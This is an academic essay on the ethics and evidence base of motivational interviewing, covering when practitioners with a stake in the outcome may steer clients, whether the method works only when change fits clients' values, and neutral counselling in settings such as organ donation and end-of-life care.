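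Miller and Rollnick's 2023 definition of MI does not specify who else may benefit from the change. Compassion remained part of the spirit of MI, and *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of MI for veterinarians, describes it as putting the client's best interests ahead of the practitioner's preferred outcome. This is a demanding version of compassion. Nadia's counsellor would prefer her to drink less, and in 2002 the developers would have called that preference an opinion and not objected to it.

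Only the developers' reputation backs these warnings, because they never licensed or policed the method. Forsberg and colleagues, including Miller, accept that this leaves a lack of control over how people use it. They also list negotiation, leadership and management among the fields that have adopted it, and raise no objection. But a negotiator always has a stake in the outcome, and a manager often has one too, along with the power to promote or dismiss. In 2002 the developers gave an employer interviewing a job applicant as an example of when not to use MI.

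### Veterinarians

Veterinarians are a good test of the rule because most of them want to help and many also have something to sell. Gates and colleagues trace MI in the profession to 2015 and found only 15 primary studies, mostly on whether training changes how vets talk. The most extensive research is on dairy herds, where vets hope farmers will do more to prevent lameness and udder infections.

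Some vets' pay depends on the revenue they bring in, and some work for corporations with revenue targets. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements may push recommendations toward profit, whether or not the vet notices. They add that a vet who dislikes uncertainty may order more tests for their own reassurance, and one who lacks experience with a treatment may steer the owner toward a more familiar one.

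Their main example is a dog with atopic dermatitis, an allergic skin disease. The vet considers a newer targeted drug the safest and most effective choice, but the owner may not be able to afford it and wants to discuss cheaper drugs with worse side effects. The vet could sound collaborative while leading the owner to a larger bill, by asking what the owner hopes for, reflecting the answers about the dog's comfort, and not responding to the remarks about money.

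The developers' rule seems to allow a vet to use MI in some conversations with owners but not in others. MI seems fine for getting an owner to feed a fat Labrador less, because the practice earns little from it. If the practice sells the newer drug and the vet gets a share, using MI to persuade the owner to choose it looks like selling a product, which the 2009 list forbids. It might also break the earlier rule against tipping the balance, since Gates and colleagues stress that several ways of treating a condition are often acceptable. They add that an owner who turns down a treatment because of its cost isn't ambivalent in the MI sense. That owner has made a practical decision, and calling it a lack of motivation would be inaccurate and disrespectful.

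The rule was also written for two people, but a vet's consultation involves an animal too. The owner pays, changes their routine and gives up the pleasure of handing out treats, while the dog gets most of the benefit. If "the client's best interests" means only the owner's, almost any expensive treatment conflicts with them. Gates and colleagues propose that vet and owner act together on behalf of an animal that can't speak for itself. In cases of clear suffering, neglect or cruelty, they want the vet to stop exploring ambivalence and stop using MI altogether. This seems right, but it also lets a vet with a revenue target use the dog's needs as a respectable reason to keep pressing the owner.

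Gates and colleagues reply that the MI spirit is the main safeguard against these risks. They say vets should be clear, at least with themselves, about where they are guiding a conversation. If a vet's preference differs from the owner's, the vet should follow the owner's as far as the animal's welfare allows, or be open about the difference. Gates and colleagues also recommend that vets keep asking themselves whose interests they are serving, and say there is no simple set of rules for when to use MI.

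That bends the developers' rule that the more you stand to gain, the less you should steer. Self-examination is a weak substitute for the rule. Gates and colleagues describe a study in which 134 MI practitioners' ratings of their own skill correlated only weakly with independent coders' ratings, and a year of monthly feedback did little to close the gap. The study was about skill, but people are unlikely to judge their own motives any better when money is involved. A vet on commission could instead give plain advice, with prices, and save evoking for decisions that don't earn the vet extra money.

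### Probation and prison

The developers offered MI training to probation officers, even though these officers can have a client locked up. The 2002 chapter includes Miller's advice from one workshop. He said the officer should explain at the outset that the job has two roles, enforcing the court's conditions and helping the client make changes that both of them think worthwhile. The officer should also warn the client that the officer will sometimes hope for a change the client doesn't want. This is good advice, because it tells the client about much of the steering.

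It doesn't deal with the probation officer's stake. The developers counted the nurse's night calls, extra paperwork and performance record as an investment. A probation officer whose client fails a drug test may well have to write a report and attend a hearing, and may have to answer questions if the client later hurts someone. Many probation officers therefore have both coercive power and an investment, by the standard the developers applied to the nurse. Under the guideline, people with both should not use MI, yet the developers used the workshop to illustrate that guideline.

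The developers may have thought the officer's stake was too small to count. Their objection in the secure unit case was to a "substantial" investment, and having to write a report is perhaps not substantial. On that reading, much depends on how an agency treats its staff. An officer whose supervisor accepts that some clients will fail is free to listen to them, but one whose promotion depends on how many clients finish treatment is much closer to the social worker who needs the bed.

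The same goes for prisons. A counsellor who has no say over release and no quota to fill is like the psychiatrist in the developers' first case, although the prisoner may doubt this. A counsellor who writes reports for the parole board and whose program needs enough graduates to keep its funding is in the position that the developers called unethical.

Defenders can point out that prisoners and probationers often want to stop using drugs, and that MI seems to help. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Office of Justice Programs, rates it "Effective" for substance use because people who received it cut down significantly more than people who received no treatment. That comparison can't establish whether clients felt free to refuse. Defenders can also reply, as Miller and Rollnick did in 2009, that even a client under a court order changes for their own reasons. That is often true, but the 2002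 guideline applied regardless. The developers already believed then that MI couldn't violate anyone's autonomy, and they still thought that power over a client combined with a stake in the outcome was sufficient reason not to use it.

The method is spreading to other people with legal power. Clark (2025), in *Deflection Encounters*, applies it to programs in which police and other first responders direct people to help instead of the courts. People may answer an officer's gentle questions cooperatively because the officer could have arrested them. Smith and Kyriacou (2025), in *Target behaviour?*, draw on one author's study of her own use of MI in children and family social work in Britain. They criticize MI's assumption that families are free to choose, because poverty limits their choices, and warn that MI can make people responsible for problems they did not cause. Parents who are afraid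 of losing a child are even less free to disagree.

Corrections staff who follow Miller's script obey the part of the rule about caution. Whether they also obey the ban depends on what they stand to lose when a client fails, which an agency could find out before booking the training.

### Police interviews

The psychologists Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues have studied police interviews that use methods derived from MI with terrorism suspects. The target behavior is talking, and the police have an obvious stake in it because they want information. They also hold the suspect in custody, and he may go to prison for what he tells them.

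In 2002, the developers gave a detective interviewing a suspect as an example of inappropriate use of MI, because the detective has both power over the suspect and an investment in the outcome. They added that good reflective listening was fine in such an interview, as long as it was only that. An officer can therefore be respectful, remind the suspect that he may stay silent, and check that they have understood him, but may not selectively draw out his reasons for talking.

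The difference may come down to a single reply. Suppose a suspect says he wants people to understand why he did it, but that his lawyer told him to keep quiet. An officer who repeats both parts is listening. If the officer repeats only the wish to be understood, he or she is doing what Nadia's counsellor did when she mentioned her sleep and her wine.

The best defense of MI in the interview room is that the alternatives are worse. Police have often got confessions by shouting, lying and threatening, and a suspect would presumably rather talk to someone who listens. Black and Forsberg, writing about HIV care, make the general point that people should compare MI with what would otherwise happen, and that it may be better despite its problems. A defender could add that information from a terrorism suspect may save lives, which is a far better reason for steering someone than selling diamonds.

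These reasons are serious and might justify the practice, but they are about benefits to other people. Since 2009 the developers have held that the change must be in the interest of the person who makes it. Some suspects may gain by talking, for instance because they are innocent and can prove it, but the police can't know that in advance and would want the others to talk as well. The developers' rule allows an interviewer to listen, but not to evoke reasons to talk, however humane the interview is.

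## Does it work only when the change fits the client's own values?

Miller and Rollnick say in the third edition of their textbook, in a passage Black and Forsberg quote, that a change has to fit the client's own goals or values in some way, and that otherwise "there is no basis for MI to work". This defense would cover even the suspect in the interview room, because it implies that if he talks, some part of him must have wanted to.

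The claim that motivational interviewing works only when the change fits the client's own values is its proponents' strongest defense, because the method itself would then protect clients. An intake worker with a bonus to earn could steer clients as hard as she liked, but she would fail with anyone whose values conflicted with the change. The claim is also a prediction that researchers can test.

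MI's developers don't seem to rely completely on the claim that it works only when the change fits the client's own values. They forbid using MI to sell diamonds, but there would be less reason to forbid this if MI could sell them only to people whose values already favored buying them. Black and Forsberg point out that, taken at face value, the defense would permit MI for any target behavior, since MI would either fail or do no wrong.

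### A value on each side

The words "in some way" matter a lot, because a client's values can support opposite outcomes. Nadia wants to be awake for her son in the evenings, which favours cutting down, but she also wants an hour to herself, which favours carrying on. A counsellor employed by a wine merchant could also have reached an outcome that fitted her values in some way, by reflecting her remark about the hour, asking what else she did for herself, and sending her home at peace with her drinking.

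The same is true of every ambivalent client. Black and Forsberg call the condition that a change fit the client's own values "very ethically undemanding", and it hardly rules anything out for the people MI is meant for. Even the executives who bought jets they didn't need presumably valued their time or liked being admired, so the purchases fit some of their values.

The defense protects clients only if it makes the stronger claim that MI fails when the change goes against what the client cares about most, all things considered. Whether that is true depends on how MI works.

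### Two hypotheses

In 2009, Miller and Rose gave two explanations for how MI works. The technical hypothesis is that a counsellor who uses MI skillfully gets more change talk and less sustain talk from the client, and that this shift predicts a change in behavior. The relational hypothesis is that empathy and the MI spirit themselves help people change, because people who feel safe and accepted can look at their problems honestly. Miller and Rose think both contribute to change.

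If clients change mostly because the counsellor listens to them, the charge of manipulation is much weaker, since the counsellor could stop steering and clients would do about as well. But if they change because the counsellor draws out their own arguments for change, it matters why voicing those arguments would lead them to act.

Miller and Rose aren't sure, but they doubt the words themselves are the cause, since chanting "I will change" a hundred times probably wouldn't help anyone. They suspect something happens out of sight, such as a decision, and that change talk is a sign of it. They compare it to an engagement, where a couple use a ring and an announcement to tell other people about a decision they have already made. The value defense fits this explanation well. The counsellor would be helping Nadia reach her own decision, and her change talk would show how far she had got.

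But the theories of Festinger and Bem, to which Miller linked the method in 1983, imply that the words themselves matter, and that idea is still current. Gates and colleagues summarize the technical hypothesis as the claim that clients believe what they hear themselves say, and *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review of short treatments for drinking, calls a similar idea central to MI. If this is right, the defense is weak, because a counsellor who influences what Nadia hears herself say also influences what she comes to believe, and those beliefs may not match what she cared about when she arrived.

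### Counsellors can change what clients say

*Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) reports an experiment on the first link in the chain, whether counsellors can increase change talk. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking, alternating between two approaches. In one, they evoked change talk and responded to it. In the other, they carried out a functional analysis, working out what led up to the drinking and what followed from it, and gave change talk no special response. Change talk made up a larger share of what the undergraduates said when the counsellors were evoking it. The difference was 1.19 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology.

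The balance of what the undergraduates said changed every time the counsellor switched technique, but their values presumably didn't. So a client's change talk depends on who is asking and how, as well as on her values.

The undergraduates may still have been telling the truth. Someone with five reasons to drink less and five reasons to carry on may just have mentioned more of the first five. Glynn and Moyers also measured what the undergraduates said, not how much they drank.

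### Does the talk predict the change?

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies of recorded sessions with 3,025 clients, most of whom had not sought treatment. It classed open questions, reflections and affirmations as "MI-consistent" skills, and confrontation, warnings and unrequested advice as inconsistent ones. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the lower five rows, a negative figure means less drinking, drug use or other risky behavior afterwards.

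| What the researchers related | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| MI-consistent skills and the amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent skills and the amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Share of the counsellor's skills that were MI-consistent, and share of change talk in the client's talk for and against change | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behavior | −0.01 (not significant) |
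| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behavior | 0.19 |
| Share of change talk and later risky behavior | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behavior | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Counsellor's MI spirit and later risky behavior | −0.04 (not significant) |

The shares are a better guide than the more impressive top two figures, because long sessions contain more of everything. They support the technical hypothesis, but only weakly. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences in how clients behaved later. If the two links really form a chain, the effect of skillful MI on behavior through client talk is roughly 0.11 times 0.16, or about 0.02, which is close to zero.

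That is probably too pessimistic. Nearly all the counsellors in these studies practiced some form of MI, so they differed little from one another, whereas Glynn and Moyers had counsellors stop evoking altogether. The same problem affects the relational hypothesis. Raters scored the counsellors' empathy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, so there were few cold counsellors to compare with the warm ones. Magill and colleagues want researchers to test it in ordinary clinics, where skill probably varies more.

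Oddly, the amount of change talk did not predict outcomes, while more sustain talk predicted worse ones. On these figures, the remark the counsellor passed over, about Nadia's hour with the wine, was a better guide to her future drinking than what she said about her sleep. If sustain talk only reflects her attachment to the wine, steering away from it hides a warning without making her any likelier to change. If voicing it strengthens that attachment, keeping her off the subject is part of how MI works, which is close to what its critics object to.

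Counting remarks may be too crude, since success in Amrhein's recordings was linked to commitment that grew during a session. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019), a smaller meta-analysis, also concluded that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others.

This evidence doesn't show whether change talk causes change or only reflects it. A client who has nearly decided to stop drinking will probably both talk about stopping and stop. In *Project PREMIR*, CASAA, an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, analyzed 118 taped sessions. It found the sequence the technical hypothesis predicts at the end of treatment, but change talk explained only a small part of the differences in drinking. Lane's *A Discourse Analysis of Client and Practitioner Talk During Motivational Interviewing Sessions*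 reviewed 30 articles from the decade to 2011 and concluded only that language may be a mechanism of change "to some degree".

### Taking the steering out

Researchers can test whether the directional part of MI causes change by randomly assigning clients to MI with or without that part. At least three trials have done something like this with drinkers.

*A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy (MET)* (Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) studied patients with mild to moderate alcohol dependence in an ordinary clinic. One group received motivational enhancement therapy, which is MI combined with feedback about the client's own drinking. Another received non-directive reflective listening, and a third had no further counselling after a feedback session. According to Miller and Rose, heavy drinking fell significantly more with the motivational therapy than in either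 of the other groups. They credit the technical part of MI, which is evoking change talk. That is reasonable, but the therapy also includes making a plan, so evoking change talk may not account for the whole difference.

Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012), in *A pilot test of active ingredients and mechanisms of change*, made a cleaner comparison. They assigned 89 problem drinkers to full MI, to "spirit-only" MI without the directive elements, or to changing on their own. As predicted, clients in full MI produced more change talk than those in the spirit-only version. After eight weeks, all three groups had cut down by the same amount. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers found that the full MI group had cut down sooner, and that extra change talk accounted for its lead over the spirit-only group in the week after the first session. Because the analysis was unplanned,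 this result only justifies further study.

A larger trial with the same three groups didn't support this. Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2017), in *Dismantling motivational interviewing*, assigned 139 drinkers and again found equal reductions. The Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* describes the trial in detail. Everyone got a session of brief advice, and two of the groups then had four 45- to 60-minute sessions. Full MI again drew out more change talk. In every group, participants went from an average of about 30 drinks a week to 25.

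An older trial comparing MI with confrontation fits the same pattern. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) reported in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* that MI drew out more change talk, but the two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking. Counselors seem to influence clients' talk much more easily than their behavior.

If evoking barely affects what people do, it can't often be making them act against their values. This seems reassuring, but a defender of MI should be wary of the argument, because a counsellor who believes it has little reason to evoke anything and could just listen.

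The trials also left out the clients who cause the most concern. Morgenstern and colleagues recruited people who had answered advertisements about drinking less. Their 2017 trial excluded anyone under a legal order to get treatment, and the Recovery Research Institute notes that many participants may already have decided to cut down, which would leave a counselor little to steer. Nadia, whose doctor sent her, would not have answered the advertisement. Raters in the 2017 trial also found the spirit-only sessions more empathic than full MI. If empathy helps, it could have made up for the lack of evoking and hidden a real effect.

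### Reinforcing whatever the client happens to say

Black and Forsberg find it implausible that MI works only on people who already have a suitable goal or value. They argue that selectively reinforcing a remark may influence behavior whether or not it expresses something the client deeply believes.

Suppose Nadia had mentioned, to be polite, that a neighbor lost weight after giving up wine. Nadia doesn't much care about her own weight, but the counsellor says, "You've noticed what it did for her," asks what Nadia would like for herself, and includes her answer in the summary. By the end, Nadia has talked about her weight for five minutes and may well think it matters to her. Lane links this side of MI to B. F. Skinner's work on reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens whatever behavior it follows, including remarks that aren't sincere.

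Change talk can also be insincere in a less obvious way. Self-determination theory distinguishes willing motivation from pressured motivation. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*, which takes this viewpoint, notes that Amrhein's coding scores "I need to stop" highly whatever the motive. A smoker may say it because he wants to be healthy or because he feels guilty. A counsellor who reinforces the remark in both cases may be strengthening the guilt.

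Black and Forsberg quote another objection, which Black and Asgeir Helgason made in 2018. Evoking talk in favor of one outcome may distort a person's decision by playing down good reasons against it, so that she never properly thinks it through. This would be a problem even if every reason the counsellor reinforced came from the client's deepest values. Nadia does love her son, but she could still make a poor decision if she never asks where else she would find an hour to herself, and she might be drinking wine again by spring.

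Research on self-persuasion gives the objection some support. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Those who were paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who were paid twenty. Festinger thought the one-dollar group came to believe the lie because a dollar was too little to justify telling it.

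The evidence for this explanation has since weakened, but the basic effect has held up better. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some arguing against the writer's own opinion. Contrary to dissonance theory, feeling free to refuse made no significant difference in the writers' later opinions. But people who had argued against their own opinion did end up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written about a neutral topic.

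Russell Fazio and colleagues (1981) ran an experiment that was closer to what an MI counsellor does. They asked some people questions that assume an outgoing person, such as what they would do to liven up a party, and asked others questions that assume a shy one. Everybody could answer, because nearly everybody is outgoing at times and shy at times. Afterwards, those asked the outgoing questions described themselves as more outgoing and behaved that way with a stranger. The choice of questions had this effect without anyone lying to them or asking them to say anything false.

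People can even be led to defend political opinions they never held. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire, and many accepted the altered answers as their own when shown them. Their opinions then shifted toward those answers, and shifted further if they had been asked to explain them. Some of the shift remained a week later.

These experiments mostly tested opinions that people held lightly, and the shifts were small. Results from writing an essay may not carry over to a habit like drinking a bottle of wine every night, and nobody has shown that an hour of MI can give someone a value she lacked. But the value defense relies on a client's sincere arguments as evidence that the change fit her values all along. The experiments weaken that evidence, because she may have started to believe those arguments during the conversation.

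### Why failure proves so little

Defenders can reply that MI would be a very poor way to control people. *Fresh Start*, a 2026 paper on a virtual reality aid to MI, puts MI's effect on drinking at between 0.25 and 0.53 standard deviations compared with no treatment or a placebo, and at about zero compared with other active treatments. More recent analyses suggest that the benefits of brief versions are smaller and fade sooner than people once thought. Miller and Rose report that even within a single well-run trial, MI has worked at some clinics and not at others.

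Motivational interviewing can also fail in expert hands. Miller wrote the rigid manual for the failed drug trial, and trained and supervised its therapists. *Motivational interviewing in drug abuse services* (Miller, Yahne and Tonigan, 2003) still found no benefit in a year of urine tests and reports from people who knew the clients. Clients can also say the right things to a counsellor without committing themselves to much. About one in nine in this trial evidently did, saying they were abstinent when their urine tests showed otherwise.

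This evidence rules out mind control, which few critics have alleged, but not manipulation. An advertisement can be dishonest even if most people who see it don't buy the product. If 15 clients in 100 cut down because of MI and the other 85 behave as they would have without it, the average effect will look modest whether those 15 acted on their deepest values or were swayed by a slanted conversation. And on Wilkinson's account, manipulation is wrong because of the way it works on people, so a high rate of refusal wouldn't excuse it.

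The value defense also implies that the clients who fail to change will be those for whom the change conflicts with what they care about. The best-studied failure doesn't fit that pattern. Miller and Rose say that the clients who did badly in the 2003 trial did not differ significantly at the start, in drug use or motivation, from those who did well. Amrhein's recordings suggested that the pace of the session was the problem. Motivation isn't the same as values, so the finding doesn't refute the defense, but it does mean that a counsellor can't take a failure as proof that the client's values were protecting her.

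The defense that motivational interviewing works only when the change fits the client's own values can't be tested without a separate record of what clients value. Otherwise, the only evidence that a change fitted a client's values is whether she changed, so any outcome is consistent with the defense.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers would have to find out what clients value before counselling starts, and someone other than the counsellor should do it. They could use the cards made by Miller and colleagues, each naming a value such as family, solitude or health, which people sort by importance. Clients could also say how each value bears on the change, since "family" might be a reason to drink less or a reason to keep the peace with a husband who drinks.

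The next step would be to randomly assign clients to full MI or the spirit-only version and see whether evoking helps only those whose values favored the change. The trial would need clients who are really torn, including some who didn't come of their own accord. It would also need many more than 139 of them, because it would compare how much evoking helps clients whose values favored the change with how much it helps those whose values didn't.

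A bolder version would randomize the direction in which counsellors steer clients. It would be wrong to steer people toward heavier drinking, but someone who wants to drink less could reasonably do it in a group or alone with a diary. People who value company should tend to prefer the group, and people who value privacy should tend to prefer the diary. Half the counsellors would evoke reasons for the group and half for the diary, with nothing to gain from either choice. If the strong version of the defense is right, counsellors will succeed when they steer with a client's values and fail when they steer against them. If they succeed about equally often in both cases, the defense is wrong, at least for choices of this size.

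The researchers should then ask clients a year later whether they endorse what they chose. A yes alone would be weak evidence, because people who have talked themselves into something tend to endorse it. It would be better to ask only after explaining to each client how evoking works, playing back part of the recording, and pointing out what the counsellor left unanswered. Nadia would hear herself mention her hour alone, and hear the counsellor reply about her sleep. She might shrug and say she is glad of it. If she felt manipulated, the card she had ranked highest a year earlier would help show whether she was right.

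## Can a practitioner choose not to steer?

A counsellor who can't tell whether a change would be good for a client could choose not to push for it. The developers call this equipoise, a deliberate decision not to favor any of the client's options. They recommend it for choices with no clearly right answer, such as whether to have children. With Nadia, the counsellor would give her hour with the wine as much attention as her sleep throughout the session.

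A counsellor in equipoise may still have an opinion. She may think a couple would make wonderful parents and take care not to show it. A mild manner isn't enough for equipoise, because a gentle counsellor can steer as much as a bossy one, and the client is less likely to notice. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, distinguishes equipoise from equanimity, the balanced way of being that MI requires in every session, including directional ones.

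### Which choices call for it

Miller wrote that paper in Stockholm in 2010, the night before he was due to speak at a symposium called "MI in Equipoise: Oxymoron or New Frontier?" It describes six clients. The first is deciding whether to have children, and Miller thinks a counsellor should not influence that decision. The second is a teenager wondering whether to use condoms, and Miller is less sure about that case. He has no doubt about steering a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. The others are a drunk driver, a soldier who plays Russian roulette, and a sex offender who is thinking about new victims.

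Miller likes the "waitress test" for doubtful cases, which his colleague Terri Moyers devised. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would mind if the counsellor sat there without an opinion. She surely would in the case of the drunk driver.

The test is good at identifying counsellors who do too little, but not those who do too much, because nobody asks the waitress whether she would object to extra pushing. She might be glad that a counsellor had talked an unemployed man into the first job on offer, since it would save her money. That gives her a stake in the outcome, and Rollnick refused to steer the injured woman because her attorney had such a stake.

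Miller also closed the symposium with *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (Miller, 2012), in which he answers "Yes" to the question in its title. He thought therapists clearly influence their clients' decisions, whether or not they know it, and concluded that they should decide consciously whether they mean to. He added that people worry more about this influence when the client isn't aware of it. In 1994 he had listed hidden processes as one possible ground for complaint, and here he seems to take that complaint seriously.

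Another speaker, Allan Zuckoff, had asked how counsellors who try not to steer would know that they had succeeded. Miller had only part of an answer. Leaving the client undecided doesn't show success, because people who want help with a decision usually want to reach one. A clinic could learn more by assigning clients to counsellors at random and comparing what they decide. If most of one counsellor's clients choose to have children and few of another's do, at least one counsellor is probably steering, even if both believe they aren't. The comparison would miss a bias that all the counsellors share.

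The speakers also disagreed about whether neutral counselling is MI. Miller and Rollnick had provisionally decided that it isn't. David Rosengren (2012), in *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories*, replied that the definition of MI had never required the clinician to have a specific behavioral goal. Miller thought the label mattered much less than finding the right thing to do.

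In *Client-centered Direction*, Wagner (2012) more usefully suggests that counselling can begin before anyone has chosen a destination, just as planes at most airports take off in the same direction wherever they are going. Counsellor and client then work out a target from what the client values and hopes for, so the counsellor doesn't choose it alone. But Wagner still wants the counsellor to reinforce progress toward change of some kind, so a client who decides her life is fine would get less encouragement to say so.

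### Steering by accident

Rogers's student Truax tested whether Rogers steered clients without meaning to. Truax asked five psychotherapists, who didn't know what he expected to find, to rate exchanges from 20 of Rogers's sessions. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, reports that Rogers's empathy and acceptance were quite likely to follow client statements that favored change and positive self-regard, and were unrelated to other kinds of remark. Statements of the first kind were also much more likely to increase over the session.

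Clients who are getting better probably say more hopeful things however their therapist responds, so Truax's 1966 findings can't establish that Rogers caused the increase in hopeful statements. They do suggest that he responded unevenly, which he denied, presumably sincerely. A counsellor's feeling of being neutral is therefore weak evidence that they are neutral.

Miller recommends a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the reasons for and against a change, asking about, affirming, reflecting and summarizing both. Benjamin Franklin recommended something similar to Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and fill them in over three or four days. He then crossed out reasons that balanced each other, sometimes two on one side against three on the other. In 1977 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon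 Mann proposed a 16-cell grid for the same purpose, hoping to spare people regret after difficult decisions.

Franklin weighed his reasons, which is different from giving each side equal time. Suppose Nadia thinks her reasons for cutting down are much stronger than her reasons for drinking. If the counsellor spends half the session on each, Nadia will spend more time on the weaker ones than she thinks they deserve. The counsellor could instead give each reason the attention Nadia thinks it deserves, but would have to judge how much that is, and could easily favour one side without noticing, as Rogers seems to have done.

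### What weighing both sides does

A decisional balance can also change what people do. *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (Miller and Rose, 2013) reviews the research published through 2012 and advises against using a decisional balance with ambivalent clients when the aim is change.

Collins and Carey randomly assigned 131 college students who were at-risk drinkers to one of three groups. One group spent half an hour talking through the pros and cons of drinking, an exercise called a decisional balance. Another did the exercise in writing, and the third only completed the assessment. Neither version of the exercise affected drinking two weeks or six months later. Carey and colleagues then ran a trial with 509 heavy drinkers. MI alone reduced drinking, but MI with a decisional balance did no better than the control condition. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded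 students of what they gained from drinking.

The effect seems to depend on whether people have already made up their minds. In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal. Undecided people became less committed to the goal, whereas those who had already decided became more committed, perhaps because they were defending their decision. Similarly, members of a fitness center who went over the pros and cons by telephone kept up their attendance better than other members.

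Miller and Rose are a little generous in calling the findings on undecided people rather consistent. The trial with 131 students found no effect in either direction, and some of the other evidence is only correlational. For example, in a study of 659 problem drinkers who had cut down, those who said they had weighed the pros and cons had more than twice the risk of relapse. But people whose resolve was already shaky may have been more likely to weigh them.

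Still, an even-handed conversation probably leaves some undecided people less inclined to change, which isn't obviously a fault. The drinking trials counted less drinking as success, so a student who thought carefully and decided not to cut down would count as a failure. To judge a neutral conversation, researchers would need to know whether people reach a decision and are content with it later. Miller (2013), in *From the Desert*, found "curiously little experimental evidence" on either point.

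### Living organ donors

*Research on MI in Equipoise* (Zuckoff and Dew, 2012) describes research with people who have offered to donate a kidney or part of their liver. The operation can't benefit donors medically and may harm them. More than 95% of donors say they would do it again, but across several studies, 24% reported significant psychological distress afterwards and 23% financial distress. The only consistent predictor of these poor outcomes is ambivalence before the operation. A seven-item questionnaire measures this ambivalence by asking, for instance, whether the donor sometimes wishes the patient would get an organ from someone who has died.

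Zuckoff and Dew designed two telephone sessions to help donors settle their doubts in either direction, and they consider it unethical for the counsellor to want to tip the decision. The counsellor promises that the family, the recipient and the transplant team won't learn what the donor says. The donor then tells the story of how they came to volunteer, and the counsellor explores their reasons for and against donating. What the counsellor does next depends on what the donor has said:

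- If the donor wants to go ahead but has lingering doubts, the counsellor leaves equipoise and uses ordinary MI to strengthen the commitment to donate.
- If the donor is leaning away from donating, the counsellor uses ordinary MI to strengthen the commitment to withdraw.
- If the donor is genuinely uncertain, the counsellor stays neutral and does a decisional balance.

This is a clever arrangement, because the donor chooses the direction before the counsellor begins to steer. But the counsellor must distinguish lingering doubts from genuine uncertainty in a phone call of 30 to 45 minutes. Zuckoff and Dew describe donors whose families expect them to donate, "black sheep" who hope a kidney will win back their relatives' love, and people who never decided but felt carried along. Any of them might say that they intend to donate. If the counsellor believes them, ordinary MI will strengthen a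 commitment that was not fully their own. In the second session donors sort cards naming their values, which may reveal some of these cases, but the exercise would be more useful before the steering starts.

Dew, DiMartini and colleagues (2013) tested the sessions in *Prevention of Poor Psychosocial Outcomes in Living Kidney and Liver Donors*. Of 184 prospective donors, 131 had some ambivalence, and the researchers randomly assigned 113 people to the MI sessions, to telephone sessions about healthy living, or to standard care. Ambivalence fell most in the MI group. Three months after surgery, that group also reported fewer physical symptoms, less pain, less anxiety and shorter recoveries. The groups didn't differ on depression, feelings about the donation or the quality of family relationships.

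These results are promising but fragile. The p-values for the benefits ran from 0.016 to 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance, and the researchers compared the groups on about ten outcomes. They want a larger trial. The results also don't show that the counsellors were neutral, since a counsellor who talked every wavering donor into surgery would have reduced ambivalence too. Comparing how many people withdrew from each group would help test for neutrality.

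### Telling the family

Some patients know they are dying and haven't told their relatives. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, ask whether staff may use MI to encourage these patients to share this with their relatives, or to let a health professional do it.

Relatives who have time to prepare for the death seem to cope better. In a Swedish study of 691 widowers whose wives had died of cancer, those who had been poorly prepared had more anxiety and sleep problems four to five years later. This finding is an association, and families who talk easily may cope better for other reasons, but it gives staff a serious reason to encourage disclosure.

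Kathryn Pollak and colleagues hold that MI in palliative care must not aim at a particular outcome, because no answer about what makes a good death is objectively correct. Black and Helgason think this goes too far, since some wishes, such as a demand to prolong life at any cost, plainly conflict with a patient's interests. But they accept that telling the family isn't always good for the patient, who may be estranged from them. The relatives may gain more than the patient, whose interests ordinarily come first in medical ethics.

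Black and Helgason conclude that there is a reason to prefer neutrality, though other reasons could outweigh it. Their objection that evoking can distort a decision applies here too, and staff seldom know enough about a patient's values beforehand to check whether it has.

They think skill may outweigh this consideration. In 2002 Miller and Rollnick conceded that neutral counselling may take more skill than steering, because the counsellor must avoid influencing the client's choice by accident. Black and Helgason compare neutral counselling to walking a tightrope and directional MI to crossing a shallow stream on stepping stones, where a slip only means wet feet. Even directional MI is hard for many people to learn. Miller describes a trial with 140 addiction professionals in which 29% of those who had only a two-day workshop became newly competent in MI, compared with 60% of those who also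 had feedback and coaching.

Black and Helgason say that staff who promise neutrality and then steer violate the patient's autonomy. So it may be better to steer openly, provided staff explain their aims and methods and get the patient's consent. Black and Helgason aren't certain that consent would excuse any manipulation that remained.

Open steering is better than false neutrality, but the argument from skill is weaker than it looks. A counsellor who tries and fails to stay neutral will still steer much less than one who succeeds at directional MI. When Miller and a colleague trained 22 probation officers in a two-day workshop, the officers' clients produced no more change talk than before. People who can't evoke change talk when they try are unlikely to evoke much of it by accident. They may frown or give unwanted advice, but a patient can see that.

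Neutrality is difficult, so practitioners have good reason not to promise too much. A nurse could make an honest promise that the patient can hold her to, such as "I'll try to go over both sides with you. Tell me if I seem to be pushing."

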